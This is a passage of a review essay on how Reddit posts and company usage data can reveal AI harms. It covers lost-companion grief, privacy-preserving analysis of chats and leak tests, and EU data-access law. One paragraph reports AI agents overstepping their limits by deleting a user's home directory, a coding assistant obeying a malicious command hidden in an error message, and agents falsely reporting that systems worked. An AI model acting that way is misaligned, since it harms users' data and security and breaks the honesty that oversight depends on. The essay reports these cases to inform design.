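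| Partial (8) | Cyberattacks and weapons; loss of human autonomy; competitive races; failures of governance; goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |
| None (3) | Concentrated power; environmental harm; AI welfare |

Some of the partial matches are weak. The only match for competitive races, in which developers neglect safety to stay ahead, is a subcategory about exaggerated marketing. A customer's complaint that a product did not live up to its advertising is little evidence of a race between developers.

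Rowe and colleagues found posts on the subjects that their taxonomy lacks, but too few to form a subcategory. Over 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and few people can link their own chatbot to a company's political power or a power station's emissions. Of the five risks that the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated most severe, the Reddit taxonomy fully covers only false information. It partly covers three others (dangerous capabilities, competitive races, and cyberattacks and weapons) and leaves out concentrated power.

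### What counts as a missed harm

Rowe and colleagues say the repository lacks four harms: algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly, training on people's data without consent, the burdens of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. They also say the repository treats privacy as a single risk, while Reddit users describe four kinds of privacy harm: exposure of personal information, leaks of commercial secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance.

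The privacy claim is mostly wrong. The researchers' own comparison matches the four kinds to three subdomains. Slattery and colleagues mention confidential intellectual property in their definition of privacy risks, and their notes cite Samsung employees who leaked company secrets by using ChatGPT for coding. They put surveillance under malicious use, and unauthorised training data under the devaluation of human work.

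Specialists had also divided privacy into categories many years earlier. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) started from Solove's well-known 2006 privacy taxonomy and revised it using 321 incidents. The repository deliberately left out frameworks about a single type of risk, so its lack of detail on a risk does not show that experts had overlooked that risk.

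A list of 47 subcategories will nearly always contain distinctions that a list of 24 does not. The repository also holds 1,725 entries beneath its 24 headings, but the researchers compared their taxonomy only with the headings. Searching the entries for the supposedly missing harms would have been a fairer test.

Even so, a finer subdivision can count. A reasonable test is whether the harm could still occur after the existing entry had been properly dealt with. One Reddit user turned off data collection in their main apps, found that major updates kept turning it back on, and began keeping a dated record of the privacy settings they had changed. A company could stop its model from leaking personal data and pay every author whose books it used, yet still turn its customers' data collection back on. The repository covers the general subject, but a developer who followed it could easily miss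 this problem.

The gig work subcategory does less well on this test. Its posts describe delivery drivers whose pay changes unpredictably or whose ratings fall because of delays they did not cause. Rowe and colleagues themselves match it to the repository's entries on unequal performance and worse jobs, and anyone seriously applying the latter would look at how an algorithm sets pay.

The burden of early adoption at work is a better candidate. Employees complained that executives who didn't understand AI's limits had ordered them to use it, and that they had to correct its output without help. The repository's notes on work cover job losses, duller tasks and pressure on wages, so a company that consulted them might not think to ask whether a new tool had created more work. The evidence is thin, though. The taxonomy has no subcategory for this harm, which the researchers noticed while reading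 samples from the 12,017 posts about misleading claims and hype. They do not say how many of those posts concerned work.

Grief over a lost companion is the clearest gap in the repository and the only one of the four with no match in the researchers' comparison. The repository's entry on overreliance includes emotional dependence, but a developer could try to discourage dependence without planning what to tell existing users before retiring a model.

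However, experts had already identified this harm. Gabriel and colleagues, whose paper is among the repository's 74 sources, had warned about developers discontinuing assistants that people depend on. De Freitas and colleagues had documented users' mourning after Replika's 2023 update, partly by comparing online posts from before and after the change. The repository's compilers most likely lost the harm when they merged so many frameworks under 24 headings. That is a fault in their summary of expert knowledge, and it does not show that foreseeing the harm required Reddit.

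### GPT-4o and the rise of agents

The collection includes 8,477 posts about lost companions, about 1.5% of the total. Their number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises followed age restrictions at the companion service Character.AI in October 2025 and its withdrawal of older models in April and May 2026. Because the peaks match several separate events, the changes probably prompted the posts.

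A peak in posts is a poor measure of how many people were grieving. The 1,482 posts that Lai (2026) studied in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, from the campaign on X to save GPT-4o, came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their feelings. In a larger study of the same movement, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 6,262 posts, or 11% of those the researchers could classify, were about collective action, and people who want a company to reverse a decision have a reason to describe their loss as a bereavement.

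Some evidence suggests that the grief is more than disappointment with a product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app or car as at losing their companion, but to mourn the companion more. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet. The same review reports that users expressed loss more strongly on Reddit after Replika's update than after the change to GPT-5, so results from companion apps may overstate the effect on ordinary ChatGPT users.

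Rowe and colleagues say the effects of these changes were visible in their data within days, far sooner than incident reports or a revised taxonomy would have shown them. The posts did appear that quickly, but the researchers analyzed them in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 launched, and built the categories knowing what had happened. People also noticed this protest without a new tool. Lai recounts that the press covered it and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

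The method might have been more useful for AI agents, whose failures were scattered among many users. Posts about agents acting without permission, and about related security problems, increased steeply in early 2026 as products that can operate a computer spread. One person returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another user's coding assistant tried to fix an installation error by running a malicious command hidden in the error message, which let an attacker into the computer. Other users said an agent had repeatedly told them a system was working when it had never set the system up.

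Earlier frameworks included the risk that agents might do things nobody asked for. Reddit users also report that they often cannot tell what an agent has done, so developers have reason to show users a log of the agent's actions, ask them to confirm serious steps, and let them undo what the agent did.

The size of the increase is less certain, because the researchers chose their 1,000 subreddits by how much people discussed AI harms there in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This could have excluded communities that complained about AI in early 2025 and then lost interest, but it would have included those that took up the subject in 2026. Harms would then appear to grow even if complaints across Reddit had stayed level. Rowe and colleagues also measured each harm as a share of all harm posts, but this does not fix the problem, because the selection favours whatever people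 were complaining about in those last two months.

### Whose harms reach Reddit

Reddit's users are younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than the general public, so Rowe and colleagues expect their taxonomy to underrepresent harms to older people, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised communities. Language models may also have written some of the posts. Running the same method on other forums could reveal harms to some of these groups, but not to people who never write about AI online.

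People also have to recognise a harm before they can post about it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report failures they encounter. Two job applicants guessed that software had made the decision to reject them because they heard back within minutes. They might not have suspected this if the rejections had come later.

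Reddit posts can still reveal some harms that a company's logs would miss. One patient wrote that their doctor's clinic used AI to take notes during appointments. The patient feared errors in their medical records, but also worried that objecting would annoy the doctors and lead to worse care. The software's logs would contain the notes but would not show that the patient had been afraid to refuse.

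## Who can see usage data

Usually only the user and the company can read a conversation with a chatbot, whereas anyone can read a complaint on Reddit. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil rights group, Nicholas (2024) gives the example of children eating Tide Pods (laundry detergent capsules). The craze was visible on TikTok, so journalists could raise the alarm and health officials could respond. If a chatbot encouraged something as dangerous in private, the public might take much longer to find out.

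The criticism by Tamkin and colleagues that frameworks need better evidence of use is hard for most people to act on. They worked at a company that has the usage logs, but a university researcher who agrees with them generally has to rely on volunteers or on whatever the companies decide to publish.

### Why the logs stay private

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold conversations, besides protecting users' privacy. Nicholas describes how researchers at UC Berkeley spent about $300 training a model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT. The model came close to matching one of OpenAI's, and a competitor could do the same with leaked logs. Logs might also show that a product works badly or that people use it to do harm. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that even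 total usage by industry or region could show competitors gaps in the market.

In August 2024, Nicholas knew of no major AI company that had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published a lot about how people use their products, but they mostly chose the questions themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such analyses "often answer the lab's questions" instead of the researchers' own.

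Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish about their models because they were worried about trade secrets. Those evaluators test models and do not study usage data. A researcher who needs a company's usage logs would probably have even less bargaining power, since an evaluator can at least test a public model without permission.

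### Proposals for access

Nicholas proposes three ways to inform researchers: data donated by users, transparency reports, and direct access to logs. Stein and colleagues want governments to collect data from companies. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, ask for independent access to conversations in which people seek emotional support. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, wants a tool like Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term changes over time.

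| Proposal | Who would see the data | What they would see | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas: donation | Vetted researchers | Chats that users choose to share | Consent that users can withdraw |
| Nicholas: transparency reports | The public | Statistics on high-risk uses, such as health and elections | No individual conversations |
| Nicholas: direct access | Approved researchers | Logs, or the results of queries on them | Secure environments, added noise, or queries run by the company |
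| Stein and colleagues | Governments and AI safety institutes | Use by industry, region and purpose, linked to incidents | Anonymised data or users' consent; controlled sharing of details about misuse |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Independent researchers and oversight bodies | Conversations about mental health | Narrow limits on access |
| Marsh | The public | Trends in what people ask | Totals that protect users' privacy |

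Donation raises the fewest privacy problems, because people decide what to share. Nicholas suggests that companies vet the researchers but have no power to block findings that hurt their brand. If companies won't help, researchers can offer a browser extension that copies what the user sees. Facebook shut down one such project, New York University's Ad Observer, in 2021. It argued partly that the project conflicted with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, but the Commission denied this. Nicholas therefore wants lawmakers to protect these tools.

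The Rutgers panel of nearly 74,000 people shows that data donation can reach a large scale, but volunteers may not resemble other users. Volunteers also can't consent for the relatives and colleagues they write about.

Companies could use transparency reports to answer specific questions from outsiders. If someone became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials could ask the company how often people consult the chatbot about that disease. Nicholas warns that the company might struggle to tell patients from people testing the chatbot because of the news. The company would also do the counting, and companies can easily turn reports about themselves into marketing.

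Stein and colleagues mainly propose connecting records that different organisations hold. A company that hosts a model could report how much each industry uses it, and application developers could report what people use their products for, such as therapy or screening CVs. Incident databases count cases but not total use, so these figures could provide a rough total for calculating rates. They could also show whether many employers relied on the same few hiring tools. Governments could request the figures at first and later require them by law, much as the UK's statistics office can require businesses to answer surveys. The plan would miss people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

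Marsh's tool would help people interpret tests of chatbots' answers, because it would show roughly how often real users ask about the subjects tested.

Vecchione and colleagues used interviews, diaries and focus groups to follow 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with ordinary tasks and gradually begun to confide. Because their reliance built up over time, each reply could look acceptable while the pattern as a whole did harm. A study of 18 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but it gives good reason to study whole chat histories instead of single exchanges. Vecchione and colleagues want companies to preserve the records investigators would need, with access "strictly scoped". They do not say who would set the limits, or whether researchers would need each user's consent.

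### Three outside studies of Claude

In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a form of direct access in which outside researchers designed studies and the company ran them. It ran each study, designed by teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, on about 250,000 conversations using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but the teams were otherwise free to publish findings that reflected badly on the company.

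The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. This finding is a good argument for letting outsiders choose the questions, though the figure depends on how Claude classified the tasks.

Anthropic acknowledges that weakness in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), explaining that its original accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. Clio's descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems; legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how often a harm occurs, a figure that harm taxonomies lack.

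The company also kept considerable control. It chose three groups it already knew, left out business customers, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly to hide how users had bypassed its safeguards. It dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories. These decisions seem reasonable, but nobody outside the company could check them against the conversations. None of the three teams set out to measure how often Claude harms people.

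Anthropic found that the pilot took a lot of time and resources. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave in 2024, running Clio on 250,000 conversations would cost about $120, so most of the time and resources probably went into designing the studies and reviewing the results by hand.

This kind of access also could not easily answer Vecchione and colleagues' question. Each study drew a separate random sample, which makes it harder to identify anyone but also prevents researchers from following one person over several months. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis if it supported such research.

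### Do the summaries leak?

Companies may use privacy as an excuse to withhold usage data, but sharing it does put users' privacy at risk. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that anyone who wanted to know their deepest fears could log in to their chatbots and read the questions. In the United States, the confidentiality rules that bind therapists do not cover these conversations, and courts can order companies to hand them over. Deleting names may not be enough, because an age, a town and a rare illness can together identify someone. If people expected strangers to read what they typed, some would stop asking for help, and their questions would be missing from the data.

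Sharing summaries instead of conversations should reduce the danger, and two studies from 2026 tested how well it works. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, sorted the conversations into clusters, and searched the cluster summaries for the planted strings.

| | Summaries that quoted users | With safeguards |
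|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters containing a planted string | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters whose summary leaked one | 50 (96.2%) | 0 |
| Planted strings leaked | 51 of 1,835 (2.8%) | 0 of 1,699 |

The safeguards were a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter that removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns.

Mehta deliberately planted strings at a rate of 60% and used summaries that quoted conversations. Clio's summaries are not supposed to quote users, so the 96.2% does not estimate how often Clio leaks. The zero is not very reassuring, because the filter searched for patterns like those of the planted strings and the test counted only exact copies. The test would have missed a summary that described a recognisable person in other words. The safeguards also removed 22 of the 54 clusters, so they could hide a rare harm.

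In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on Clio. They ran their own copy of Clio on WildChat conversations mixed with artificial ones about 100 imaginary patients. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and at least one symptom, could add other conversations to the data, and tried to learn the patient's illness from Clio's summaries.

The attack gave a confident answer for 65% of patients when the copy used Qwen models and 17% when it used Claude models, given an attacker who knew one symptom and a dataset of about 1,000 conversations. Nearly all of these answers were right with Qwen, and all were right with Claude. The 65% in the paper's abstract therefore does not describe the kind of model Anthropic uses. Larger datasets also protected patients better. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients for whom the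 attack gave a confident answer fell from 26% in 1,000 conversations to 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious breach, and a system that promises privacy to everyone should meet a higher standard. But their test was easier for the attacker than real use would be, because the patient's conversation was always in the data. Anthropic draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations, so most attacks on a particular person would fail because that person's conversations would not be in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues also left Clio's final privacy check out of their main tests, although they found separately that such checks missed major leaks.

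Anthropic commissioned an audit of the results from its pilot. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries, without identifying any. The team worked from finished results, so the audit did not test an attack in which someone adds conversations beforehand. Anthropic considers that attack possible but impractical, partly because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design in advance. On this evidence, the risk to any one user looks small, but it could grow as Anthropic lets more people design studies.

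### Why differential privacy suits numbers better than prose

Annamalai and colleagues doubt that any combination of filters will be enough and want a formal guarantee. The best-known one is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the process that turns a dataset into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

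Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A reader could learn very little about that person from the result.

This is fairly easy to do for a count. If each person counts once, removing someone changes the total by at most one, and a company can hide that change by adding random noise. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. Noise of that size hardly matters if 40,000 people asked about headaches, but if a chatbot encouraged 20 people to harm themselves, the published figure could easily be 6 or 34.

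A written summary has no equivalent of adding or subtracting 14. One unusual conversation could change a whole sentence. Choosing the right amount of noise requires knowing the most that a single conversation could change a language model's output, which is hard to calculate. Swapping words at random might make the summary unreadable without removing the diagnosis.

A company could instead count keywords, add noise to the counts, and have a model write a summary using only the keywords with high noisy counts. The summary would keep the guarantee because the model would never see the conversations. But it would lose context and rare subjects, so it might report that people discussed medication and sleep without showing that a chatbot had told them to stop taking their pills. Annamalai and colleagues name one existing system with formal guarantees, URANIA. Mehta suggests differential privacy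 for numerical statistics.

### What the law requires

Stein and colleagues point to two articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The incident reports will go to public authorities, and neither article gives outside researchers a right to conversation logs.

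Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may give researchers more access to usage data. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, press release, 31 August 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

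Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that Article 40 of the Act will then allow vetted researchers to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Unvetted researchers will have a right only to data that is already publicly accessible. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

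It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation applies to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. But Nicholas noted in 2024 that the EU might treat an exchange with a chatbot as a private conversation, which Article 40 would exclude. If so, researchers could study which newspapers ChatGPT cites, but not how it answers someone who is losing touch with reality.

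Nicholas pointed to bills in the US Congress that could give researchers access to data, including the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Vecchione and colleagues want companies to report incidents, including early signs of dependency, to state attorneys general. Such reports would help investigators find harmful cases, but would not by themselves show outsiders how most people use chatbots.

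People can also use privacy law to obtain their own conversations and pass them on. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people the right to take their data elsewhere. When Nicholas checked five leading chatbots in 2024, only ChatGPT let users download their chats.
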